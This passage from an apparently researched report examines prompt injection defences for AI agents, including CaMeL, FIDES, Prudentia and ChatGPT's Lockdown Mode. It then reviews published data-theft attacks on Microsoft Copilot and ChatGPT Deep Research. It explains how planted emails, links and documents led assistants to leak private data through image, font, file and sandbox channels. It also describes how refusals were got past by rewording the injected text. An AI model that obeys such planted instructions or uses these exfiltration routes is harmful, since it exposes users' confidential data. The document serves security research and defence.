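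The other gap is that the ordinary code around the interpreter retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so enough attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. Both gaps matter to anyone who wants to call the design proven. They are probably hard to exploit through an email, because the attacker can't write the program and would need a program that happened to have the right structure.

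Garby and colleagues closed such gaps in a small programming language for agents. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that secret or untrusted data cannot influence results it shouldn't, except that an observer may learn something from whether a program finishes. Developers can make exceptions by marking data as trusted, and the proof doesn't protect against a bad exception. In 1,296 attacked runs of their agent, two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

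### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but other groups that reran it found that its policy checks greatly reduced the number of tasks it completed. Garby and colleagues had CaMeL attempt the 16 banking tasks three times each. It completed 18 of 48 attempts with the checks on, and about twice as many with them off. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran the 21 tasks set in Slack, a workplace chat service, with four recent models. CaMeL completed four to six tasks with the checks on, depending on the model, and 13 to 17 with them off. CaMeL separates planning from reading even when the checks are off, so these comparisons measure only the effect of the checks, not that of the separation.

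*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks and that none of the 629 attacks on it succeeded. SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the agent choose its actions one at a time, completed 59 tasks but did not stop every attack.

All three groups compared CaMeL with their own systems, so they had little reason to tune its policies. The benchmark also counts some sensible refusals as failures. Several banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the behavior an injection exploits. Garby and colleagues quote Zhou's team as saying that many of the Slack tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". A completion rate near 100 percent on such tasks would suggest weak security, unless a person had approved the risky steps.

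### FIDES and the price of reading first

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it. If the model opens the variable, FIDES treats the model's later decisions as untrusted, and its policies block most actions that have significant consequences.

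The planning model can also query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A malicious email can make the answer false, but a single bit is too small to carry an instruction. A policy can therefore let the assistant create a calendar entry based on that answer.

FIDES has two basic policies. One allows a consequential action only if untrusted text did not influence the decision to take it. The other lets data go only to people who already have permission to read it. Either might have stopped EchoLeak, but only if Microsoft had applied it before the victim's browser displayed Copilot's answer, which is when the data left. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless by default, though they note that developers can check those too. An architectural fix for Copilot would have to treat displaying an answer as a way of sending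 data.

The guarantee covers only direct flows of data. An observer who sees which tools the assistant calls, and in what order, may still infer something private. The proof also doesn't cover timing or message length. Costa and colleagues rejected a stricter guarantee because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action once the assistant had used a tool that might read something private.

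Their tests include an undefended agent, so they show the full drop in performance caused by the protection. The first three columns of figures show the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking. The last shows the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Setting | Undefended agent | Same agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks | Steps depend on what the agent reads |
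|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four settings, completion fell from about 84 percent to 50 percent, while the number of successful attacks fell from 152 to none, once Costa and colleagues had excluded cases that AgentDojo misjudged. Completion fell most in banking and Slack, where many tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do. In travel, it fell instead because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a model that reasons at length before acting, FIDES's completion rate for travel rose from 41 to 68 percent. Better models can therefore recover some of the lost completion, but they can't make it safe for an agent to follow instructions in untrusted files.

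### Design patterns for narrower assistants

A developer can avoid much of this complexity by building an assistant for a narrower job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that differ in how much influence they leave an attacker.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
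| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | What the calls contain, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | A planning model handles untrusted text only by reference | The values behind the references, such as an address |
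| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Values that the program uses, within any policies |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The action or search that the request produced |

The last pattern mainly guards against attacks by the user. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The system turns the customer's message into a database search, then deletes the message before the model writes the quote.

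The patterns limit the harm even where they can't remove it. If a recruiter's assistant uses a separate model for each CV, a hidden line in one CV can still raise that applicant's score, but it cannot lower the other applicants' scores.

### Successors in 2026

Later designs try to let an agent read first and act afterwards. Zhou and colleagues have the model write programs in Haskell, a language whose type checker can determine what effects a program might have. The checker rejects programs with forbidden effects before they run. After the agent reads untrusted data, its privileges drop to those of the data's source. This system completed roughly twice as many of the Slack tasks as CaMeL with policies on.

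AgentDojo's ready-made attacks could no longer show whether the policies worked, because all four of the recent models resisted all 105 of them even with the policies off. Zhou and colleagues therefore altered the software so that any part of the agent that received an injection would carry it out, which matches the assumption behind this view. Up to 42 percent of these forced injections succeeded without policies, depending on the model, and none succeeded in 2,940 runs with them. This result holds however persuasive an attacker is, provided the policies cover every harmful action.

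With Anthropic's Opus 4.7, the policies cut the number of user tasks completed under attack from 523 of 735 to 351. That is still a large loss, but smaller than CaMeL's in the reruns.

Assistants that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case. They normally look at the screen after every click, which would expose the planning model to whatever an attacker had put there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for situations it might meet, such as a cookie notice. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and about half the steps were fallbacks that never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

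It also had a gap that policies could not easily close. An attacker could put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the model that looked at the screen would direct the click there. The planning model had allowed for closing a cookie notice, so the click was part of the approved program. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning to check. Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer-use agents can only be protected probabilistically against such attacks, which brings back the problems of a measured success rate.

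### What companies have shipped

The commercial protections closest to this view are cruder than CaMeL. Zhou and colleagues note that Google's Chrome limits which websites its browsing agent can read or change. OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the mode as deterministic, meaning it switches features off regardless of what the model writes.

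Users lose many features when they turn on Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date, and its ordinary answers may not include images. Agent mode and deep research stop working. ChatGPT can't download files to analyse, and users can't give network access to code that it writes in its Canvas editor. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks apps from contacting outside services or making changes where that conflicts with its protections. Users can still upload files and generate images. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* judges that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. OpenAI says that most users don't need the mode.

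According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the protection does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding agent. On managed business plans, an administrator decides which apps remain available, and an app that can write somewhere an attacker can read would reopen a route for data to leak. Users with personal accounts can switch the mode off for a single chat. OpenAI does not guarantee that data can't leak, and warns of risks from apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques.

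Lockdown Mode is partly an architectural fix and partly a large channel-level patch. Code outside the model limits what an injected instruction can do if the model obeys it, but it does this by closing channels, in addition to OpenAI's usual check on web addresses. Unlike most channel-level patches, it closes many channels at once, before anyone has reported a leak through them. OpenAI made the mode optional, which suggests the company considers it too restrictive to impose on everyone.

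In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for features such as network access in Codex. It will remove the label from a feature once it decides that better security has reduced the risk enough. The label therefore shows users that OpenAI considers the problem unresolved, unlike a CVE record marked "fixed".

### Who writes the policies, and who approves the exceptions

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that people must write and maintain security policies. Willison is nervous about asking this of ordinary users, since he still struggles with Amazon's cloud permissions after two decades in application security. He hopes for good defaults and a clear interface.

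Developers must document the format of each tool's results in advance, because the planning model writes its program before it sees any tool's output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, calls this a modest, one-time task. Writing policies may take longer. As *CaMeLoT* points out, a CaMeL policy checks each call separately, so a daily limit on payments would need an additional mechanism. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could easily be extended to check earlier actions.

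FIDES needed only three general policies for all of AgentDojo, which suggests that the work is manageable for a fixed set of tools. But its designers could use the benchmark's attacks to label the data, marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack used it. A company labelling its own mailboxes can't look up which fields attackers will use.

When a policy blocks a legitimate action, someone has to approve the exception. Kolluri and colleagues argue that studies exaggerate how much protection limits an agent, because they compare a protected agent that isn't allowed to ask for help with an undefended agent that may do anything. Real products often ask for approval already. GitHub's coding assistant in Microsoft's VS Code editor, for example, asks before any tool call that does more than read. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that agents could finish without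 asking anyone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action finished 24.3 percent of the tasks without asking, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 59.1 percent for their own system, Prudentia.

Prudentia improves on FIDES by giving the planning model the policies, so that the model can look for a plan that needs no approval. Prudentia can also let the user vouch for a document once. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of each job. This saves effort, but a user who vouches for a malicious email approves all ten actions at once.

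These figures count the approvals an agent would have needed, assuming people would approve the right ones. In practice, people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them. Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways its rule can fail. Fewer requests should help, but the experiment can't show by how much because no one in it had to decide whether to approve an attack.

### False content that triggers no action

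Injected text can mislead even when policies are correct and users are careful. In the FIDES paper's example, a user asks for a summary of three emails, one of which contains an instruction to produce an empty summary. The quarantined model follows the instruction, and the assistant sends the empty summary to the right person without taking any unauthorised action or leaking anything. OpenAI similarly warns that, in Lockdown Mode, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer.

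The AgentDojo benchmark can misclassify such cases. In one travel task, an attacker plants a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews of the hotel the user wants to book. An agent described in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) booked the correct hotel but quoted the reviews, and this counted as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer. CaMeL's designers reported the same kind of false alarm. Quoting a review is harmless if the user can see that it's a quotation, but a summary that presents the planted recommendation as the assistant's own advice could cost the user money.

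Garby and colleagues regard these cases, along with payments made on a file's instructions, as the limit of what data tracking can achieve. Labels record where a statement came from, but can't show whether it's true. An interface could show readers which parts of an answer came from strangers, but that would not help a recruiter who has too many CVs to read and relies on the assistant instead.

### What would show that the cost is acceptable

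The benchmarks don't measure how often real users ask an assistant to do something that depends on a stranger's text. This matters more than any average, because CaMeL and FIDES lose most of their usefulness on such tasks. In AgentDojo, the share of these tasks ranges from 5 percent for office work to almost 44 percent for banking, but researchers invented the tasks. A vendor could measure the real share from its logs, with users' consent.

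A change of design may even help an agent complete simple tasks. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on posting a comment and upvoting a post in WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents. It blocked every attack, needed no approvals, and in nearly every test completed more tasks than the undefended agent, which the injected text often confused. With GPT-4o on a simulated Reddit, the completion rate rose from 36.1 to 55.6 percent.

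The best evidence would come from a trial in which employees use a protected assistant for their own work over several months. Researchers would count the tasks it completes, the legitimate actions it blocks and the hours administrators spend on policies. They would also plant harmless simulated attacks among the approval requests to see how many employees approve them. Researchers should compare the results with whatever the company would otherwise use. An assistant that completes half its tasks might be welcome at a company that now bans assistants from confidential mail, but intolerable at one whose staff already use an unrestricted assistant.

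### Whether the root cause is gone

An architectural fix does not change the model itself. CaMeL's quarantined model followed the instruction in the attacker's email about Bob's address, and "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", the paper that introduced CaMeL, states that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved". By contrast, a parameterised query stops a database from treating a value as a command.

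The fix does, however, remove a cause in the application. Ravia's complaint about EchoLeak was that an outsider's email could direct Copilot to data inside the company. In CaMeL, the email can supply a value but can't determine which files the program opens or where it sends them, unless the user has asked the assistant to follow the email's instructions. If Copilot had worked this way and had applied its policies to the display of answers, EchoLeak would have failed even if Microsoft hadn't known about the overlooked link format or the Teams relay.

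People who locate the root cause in the application can therefore say that the design removes it, while those who locate it in the model can say that the design only makes the model's obedience harmless. For stolen mail, this disagreement is mostly about wording. For the recruiter's screening model, it has practical consequences, because no policy on later actions can correct a wrong verdict.

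## Whether closed channels stay closed: Microsoft Copilot

Microsoft has fixed leaks in Copilot one path at a time, starting in 2023 with an image leak that Johann Rehberger reported in Bing Chat, which Microsoft later renamed Copilot. Rehberger recalls on Embrace The Red that Microsoft was the first vendor to fix a leak of this kind. If an assistant has a limited number of such paths, fixing them should eventually make new leaks rare. Copilot has the longest public record of any family of assistants, so a decline should appear there first.

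Researchers have published five named attacks on Copilot since EchoLeak. Rehberger found Copirate 365. Varonis, a data security company, found three others. Its researcher Dolev Taler described two of them in *Reprompt* (2026) and *SearchLeak* (2026), and TechRadar reported the third, CoSnitch, in *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The latest attack, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026), comes from Cato AI Labs, which found EchoLeak under its former name, Aim Labs. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) gives the date Microsoft patched each of ReLeak's three channels.

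The attacks affect different products. Consumer Copilot serves people with personal accounts, while Microsoft 365 Copilot works with a company's mail, files and chats. Fixing one doesn't necessarily fix the other. Rehberger notes that more than 80 Microsoft products now have "Copilot" in their names.

| Attack and product | Entry point | Channel | Reported | Patched | Severity | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
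| Reprompt, consumer Copilot | Link containing a request | Copilot opens the attacker's address | Not stated | By January 2026 | No score | Not stated |
| Copirate 365, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Shared document | Font that a preview loads | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | CVSS 5.3; Microsoft "critical" | Not stated |
| Copirate 365, consumer Copilot | Uploaded file | Edge browser opens the attacker's address | Not stated | Blocked by spring 2026 | No separate score | Probably input filtering |
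| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link containing a search | Image that Bing fetches | Not stated | By June 2026 | CVSS 6.5 or 7.5; Microsoft "critical" | Unspecified server-side fix |
| CoSnitch, Copilot (edition not stated) | Malicious link | Not stated | Not stated | By 19 August 2026 | Not stated | Unspecified server-side fix |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Image that Bing fetches | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 | No public score | Unspecified server-side fix |
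| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Link in a file Copilot generates | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 | No public score | Unspecified server-side fix |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | Code that reaches the network | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | CVSS 8.6; Microsoft "critical" | Unspecified server-side fix |

### An entry point that worked again in another product

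Reprompt began with a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained a request, and Copilot carried it out as soon as the page opened, using the victim's signed-in session. The request made Copilot put personal data into a web address on the attacker's server and open that address.

Microsoft had a safeguard against this, but it checked only the first web request. Taler saw it remove a test phrase from that request, then let the phrase through when Copilot repeated the step. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, each based on what Copilot had just sent. The exchange continued after the victim closed the chat, and nobody could tell from the original link what the attacker would later take.

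Microsoft had patched consumer Copilot by the time Varonis published in January, and Varonis told business customers that Reprompt did not affect them. Five months later, Varonis used the same entry point in SearchLeak against the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Taler writes that the team was surprised it worked there, given the extra guardrails business products are supposed to have. Varonis's January statement may have been accurate for Reprompt as a whole, but it didn't mean the business product was safe from requests hidden in links.

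SearchLeak also needed two older kinds of web flaw. Copilot wrapped any HTML in its answers so that the browser would treat it as plain text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. GitLab Duo had leaked source code through much the same timing error in 2025. Copilot's content security policy (CSP) would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, so the image address pointed to Bing, which the policy allowed. Bing's search-by-image service then fetched the supposed picture from an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen text. The Teams service in EchoLeak had relayed data in the same way.

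In August, CoSnitch again used malicious links and combined them with instructions planted in Copilot's long-term memory, according to TechRadar. Rehberger had shown memory tampering in both consumer and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft reported both problems fixed in December 2025. Memory tampering therefore seems to have worked again after a fix, although Varonis may have used a different technique from Rehberger's.

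### Copirate 365 and the HTML preview

Rehberger noticed in September or October 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot had gained an in-chat preview for web pages it had written. On 16 October, he reported a way to leak data through the preview.

The preview removed image tags from these pages, but a web page can also load outside resources through its style sheet, which controls its appearance. Rehberger asked Copilot to suggest ways of doing this, and it found one that loaded a background image. The CSP limited where images could come from, but he found that its rule for fonts was looser. Copilot could write private text into a font's address, and the browser would send that text to his server when it requested the font.

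Copilot showed the page's source code by default, so the browser loaded nothing until the user switched to the preview. Rehberger got around this by injecting an instruction for Copilot to open the preview. In his demonstration, a user opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting to Copilot, which then looked up an email containing a code and leaked it.

Microsoft confirmed the flaw in November, paid a bounty in December and finished the repair in March, 140 days after the report. That is close to the five months it took to fix EchoLeak, although Microsoft had already dealt with a similar case.

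Embrace The Red gives a reason to expect more leaks of this kind. The CSP differed between Word, Excel, SharePoint and the other places where Copilot appears. Its lists of approved sites included test environments and, to judge by the names, sites that individual employees had added. Rehberger concludes that the policy isn't a reliable security boundary in Copilot. Even if Microsoft repairs every relay that researchers report, others could remain on the lists.

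Rehberger also combined the font channel with Copilot's memory. A planted memory told Copilot to leak any password or code that the user mentioned in later conversations, so one document could compromise an account until someone deleted the memory. Microsoft reported the persistent version fixed on 6 December, three months before it closed the font channel. Rehberger suspects that the fix for memory tampering consisted of more training and filtering of incoming text, which would have hardened the model but left the channel open.

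### The three channels of ReLeak

Like EchoLeak, ReLeak starts with an unopened email. When the victim asks Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions in it. Microsoft's XPIA classifier again failed to catch them. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot would not follow blunt commands but did follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Cato then got the data out through three channels.

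One channel was an image in Copilot's answer, with the data in the image's URL. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server. Microsoft tracks this flaw as CVE-2026-124115.

Another channel, CVE-2026-124132, depended on Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Copilot put a link containing the data into a new file and saved the file in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage services. Microsoft's servers then followed the link while processing the file in the background. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that the requests reached Cato's server between one and eight minutes after the chat ended, even though nobody had opened the file. Closing the chat would not have stopped the leak. A stricter CSP would not have stopped it either, because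 the requests came from Microsoft's servers, not the browser.

The last channel was Copilot's code interpreter, which runs model-written Python programs in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from everything else. Microsoft promises in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox, according to Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*. Cato broke that isolation (CVE-2026-78501) and had the code send confidential data to an outside server without relaying it through a Microsoft service.

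The sandbox flaw should trouble people who favour architectural fixes, because code outside the model was supposed to make the leak impossible whatever the model did. The principle is still sound, but customers who trusted the documentation were relying on a control that didn't work as described. The flaw is also the easiest of the three to call a vulnerability, because even someone who regards prompt injection as a permanent weakness would expect a sandbox described as having no network access to block network connections.

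Microsoft patched the sandbox first, 28 to 50 days after Cato's report, depending on when in the reporting period Cato sent it. The file and image channels took 83 to 109 days. A sandbox that breaks a documented rule may be easier to assign to a team and repair than a leak that involves Copilot and a separate service such as Bing. Aim said finding the right teams slowed the EchoLeak repair.

Cato's researchers found the flaws by directing AI agents that generated tests, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Antipov adds that customers can give the code interpreter to agents they build in Agent Builder and Copilot Studio, but that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those products.

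Microsoft made all three repairs on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Pixel Magazine nevertheless told readers that the problem was solved for those who keep Microsoft 365 up to date. When Faisal wrote, two days after the disclosure, two of the three CVE records were still marked "reserved", meaning they had numbers but no descriptions, so customers had to rely on Cato and the press to learn what had happened.

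Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI systems and has a commercial reason to say so. Still, the same group got past the same classifier in the same product with the same kind of email, whatever Cato thinks of Microsoft's progress.

### Whether ReLeak reopened SearchLeak's route through Bing

SearchLeak and ReLeak both sent data out through an image that Bing fetched. Antipov calls the two channels analogous and points out that SearchLeak needed a click. It needed one because it started from a link, while ReLeak started from an email. That difference in entry point doesn't affect whether Bing did the same thing in both attacks.

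SearchLeak used Bing's search-by-image service. Antipov, Faisal, Pixel Magazine and Punto Informatico don't name the service that ReLeak used, so their accounts are consistent with three explanations.

Microsoft may have repaired SearchLeak without changing Bing. The attack needed a request hidden in a link, a browser that displayed HTML too early and Bing's fetch, so changing any one of these would have stopped it. SearchLeak displayed its image using raw HTML, exploiting the delay before Copilot neutralised it, whereas ReLeak used Markdown. If Microsoft only made Copilot neutralise HTML sooner, the route through Bing stayed open to anyone who found another way to display an image.

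Alternatively, Microsoft may have stopped search-by-image from fetching such addresses, and Cato may have found another Bing service that fetched them. ReLeak would then have used a new channel on the same approved site. Or Microsoft may have closed the route and accidentally reopened it in a later update. This is the only explanation in which a closed channel reopened. Microsoft had little time to make such a mistake, since it published SearchLeak's record on 4 June and Cato reported its findings eight to eleven weeks later.

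The new CVE number can't decide between them, because an incomplete repair and a separate channel can both lead to one.

Whichever explanation is right, bing.com was already on Copilot's list of approved sites when Aim Labs published the list in June 2025. A year later, Taler advised security teams to treat any approved site that fetches addresses on request as a possible leak. If Microsoft had stopped all of Bing's services from fetching addresses supplied by Copilot, it would have blocked both attacks, whichever service ReLeak used.

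### Why SearchLeak has several severity ratings

Press reports rated SearchLeak from "medium" to "10/10". Most of the disagreement comes from one field in the CVSS formula, which records whether the attack requires the victim to do something.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's record as published on 4 June, which gives the vulnerability a score of 6.5 ("medium") and lists user interaction as required. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assumed no interaction and scored it 7.5 ("high"). Both scores have an impact value of 3.6. They differ only because requiring a click lowers the exploitability value from 3.9 to 2.8. The attack that Varonis published needs a click, so 6.5 fits it better.

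A later copy of the record, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), has the higher base score of 7.5 and lists the flaw as missing authentication, whereas the June record listed command injection. It also gives a "temporal" score of 5.7, which adjusts the base score for whether working attack code and an official fix exist. Here the base score is multiplied by 0.91 × 0.95 and rounded up, which gives 5.7 for the old base score of 6.5 but 6.5 for the new one. The page therefore seems to combine the new base score with a temporal score calculated from the old one.

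Microsoft rated SearchLeak "Critical" on its own severity scale, according to The Next Web. The rating is of little use for ranking Copilot flaws, because Microsoft also gave it to Copirate 365, which has a CVSS score of 5.3 in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), and to another flaw with a score of 9.8.

TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported that Microsoft had rated SearchLeak "10/10 critical", but that score isn't in any of the records. Taler had written that Microsoft gave the flaw a "max severity rating of critical", and TechRadar may have taken "max" to mean the highest possible score.

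ReLeak's sandbox flaw raised the same issue. According to Antipov, Microsoft raised the flaw's score from 7.4 to 8.6. A flaw that crosses a security boundary and exposes confidential data scores 7.4 if it requires user interaction and 8.6 if it doesn't. Other combinations of ratings could produce the same scores, but a dispute over what counts as interaction would be unsurprising when the victim only asks Copilot a question.

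### Microsoft's layers of defence

In its July 2025 post on indirect prompt injection, Microsoft describes several layers of defence. To prevent attacks, it gives the model stricter standing instructions and marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, a method Microsoft calls spotlighting. To detect attacks, it runs classifiers over incoming text. Microsoft acknowledges that these measures are probabilistic and will miss some injections.

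The remaining layers are meant to limit the damage. Copilot works within the user's permissions, companies can label sensitive files to restrict their use, some actions need the user's consent, and ordinary code blocks known ways of sending data out.

The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot succeeded because its limits did not cover what the attackers did. Permissions did not prevent attacks such as EchoLeak, and ReLeak did not trigger a request for consent. Blocking known channels could not stop data from leaving in a font's URL until Rehberger disclosed that channel. This kind of blocking improves after each report but offers little protection against the first person to find a new channel, who may not be a researcher.

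The layers did make the attacks harder. SearchLeak needed three separate flaws, and Taler writes that it would have failed if any one of them had been missing. Rehberger had to get past an image filter, a CSP and a default setting. But AI agents now do part of this work, as they did for Cato, so each additional layer may take an attacker less time to get past than it used to.

Rehberger recommends a broader limit on outgoing requests. Google and OpenAI check whether a web address already appears in a search index of public pages before their assistants open it automatically. An address containing someone's private email almost certainly won't be in that index. He doesn't think Copilot uses this check yet. He says attackers can still leak small amounts of data past it, and it would not have helped with a sandbox that let code contact the network directly. But for images and fonts, it would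 replace a list of known bad channels with a rule that covers unknown ones.

### New features and old services

Cato attributes the series to Copilot's new abilities. Displaying images, writing files and running code each gave data another way out. Copirate 365 fits this explanation well, since Rehberger reported the preview within weeks of first seeing it. So do ReLeak's file and sandbox channels, and the tool Microsoft added in late 2025 that let consumer Copilot control the Edge browser.

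The explanation fits the rest of the record less well. Bing was on the approved list before any of these attacks, and Varonis had reported the danger of requests hidden in links before it used them against the business product. Better security reviews of new features would probably have caught the font channel, but they would not have caught SearchLeak unless Microsoft had also searched its existing products for the flaws that researchers had found elsewhere.

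Besides the named attacks, Microsoft published at least six information disclosure flaws in Copilot products between March and June 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) covers one in the phone apps, which, unlike the hosted service, have version numbers that customers can check. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) each have a one-sentence description that mentions injection but does not name a channel.

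Some of the six may have nothing to do with injected instructions. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-54130* (2026) describes the flaw scored 9.8 as missing authentication, which sounds like an ordinary access problem. But the later copy of SearchLeak's record has the same description, and SearchLeak was a prompt injection, so anyone counting Copilot's injection leaks from these records will have to guess.

### Why a list of successes can't measure the supply

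By December 2026, repairs had not visibly exhausted the possible attacks on Copilot. Cato alone reported three working channels in just over three weeks. These attacks don't rule out that Copilot was getting safer.

Researchers publish successful attacks but rarely count failed ones. Suppose a team finds three leaks in 1,000 attempts one year and three in 10,000 the next. The product would have become much harder to attack, but the public would see three leaks each time. Cato's use of AI agents makes this plausible, because agents can try far more variations than people can.

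Researchers also return to products they know. Varonis found three of the five named attacks, Cato's team had already found EchoLeak, and Rehberger has reported leaks to Microsoft since 2023. A successful report brings a bounty and publicity, and Copilot's access to company data makes it an attractive target. An assistant with no published leaks may be safer than Copilot, or researchers may have studied it less.

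The record also contains no evidence that anyone was harmed. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* found no reports of active exploitation of SearchLeak, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak. The introduction to Faisal's article attributes the statement about ReLeak to Microsoft, but the article itself attributes it to Cato. The difference matters because Microsoft can search its own server logs and Cato can't. Microsoft's customers may also lack evidence of some attacks. Rehberger found that, as of April 2026, changes to Copilot's memory left no entries in the audit log, so a company could not have searched that log for planted memories.

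### Data that would settle the question

Microsoft could resolve the doubt about Bing by naming the service involved in each attack and the step each repair closed. Doing so now would not help attackers much, since neither attack still works. After each major update, Microsoft could also rerun every reported attack, with small variations, against all Copilot products to check whether closed channels have stayed closed. Varonis did an informal version of this when it tried Reprompt's entry point on the business product.

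Measuring the supply of new attacks requires constant search effort. An independent team could give the same AI agents the same budget every three months and record every attempt, including failures. It should report results for old and new features separately. If the agents find fewer and fewer leaks in features that haven't changed, repairs are leaving fewer to find there, and the remaining leaks come from new features. If the number doesn't fall, the repairs make little difference to an attacker who is willing to keep looking.

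Duplicate reports would provide another estimate. Suppose one team finds ten leaks and a second team, working independently, finds eight, including four that the first team found. The second team has found 40 percent of the first team's leaks. If it also found about 40 percent of all leaks, its eight imply a total of about 20. If the teams had only one leak in common, the estimate would be about 80.

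Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations. The estimate comes out too low when the teams look in the same places, because they then find more of the same leaks. Microsoft is well placed to try the method, since its bounty programme has to identify duplicates anyway. The public record contains only one possible duplicate, the route through Bing, and outsiders can't tell whether it is a duplicate.

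## Whether closed channels stay closed: ChatGPT and Salesforce Agentforce

The public record is clearer for ChatGPT and Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, than for Copilot. For both ChatGPT and Agentforce, researchers have described the rule added after one leak and how a later attack sent data out without breaking that rule.

### ShadowLeak and the addresses ChatGPT composed

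ChatGPT's Deep Research mode spends up to half an hour reading websites and any accounts the user has connected, then writes a report. In June 2025 the security company Radware found that a single email could make it leak personal details from the user's Gmail inbox. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports that the agent added an employee's name and home address to the end of a web address on the attacker's server, then opened that web address with its own browsing tool. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user saw nothing and the user's employer had no network traffic to inspect.

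When ShadowLeak appeared, OpenAI's defence against a very similar leak was eighteen months old, but it did not cover the tool that the attack used. Rehberger had told the company in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data through image addresses. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI responded that December with a check called url_safe, which tested whether an image's address was safe to load. Rehberger later found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked the check in places. Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages that Deep Research could open.

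At first, the model refused plain requests to send personal data and sometimes searched the web for a suspicious address instead of opening it. Radware kept rewording the email until the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. After the fix, ChatGPT could open an address only in the exact form it had received. It refused to add anything to the address, even when instructed to by a user or in an email.

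### ZombieAgent and the choice of address

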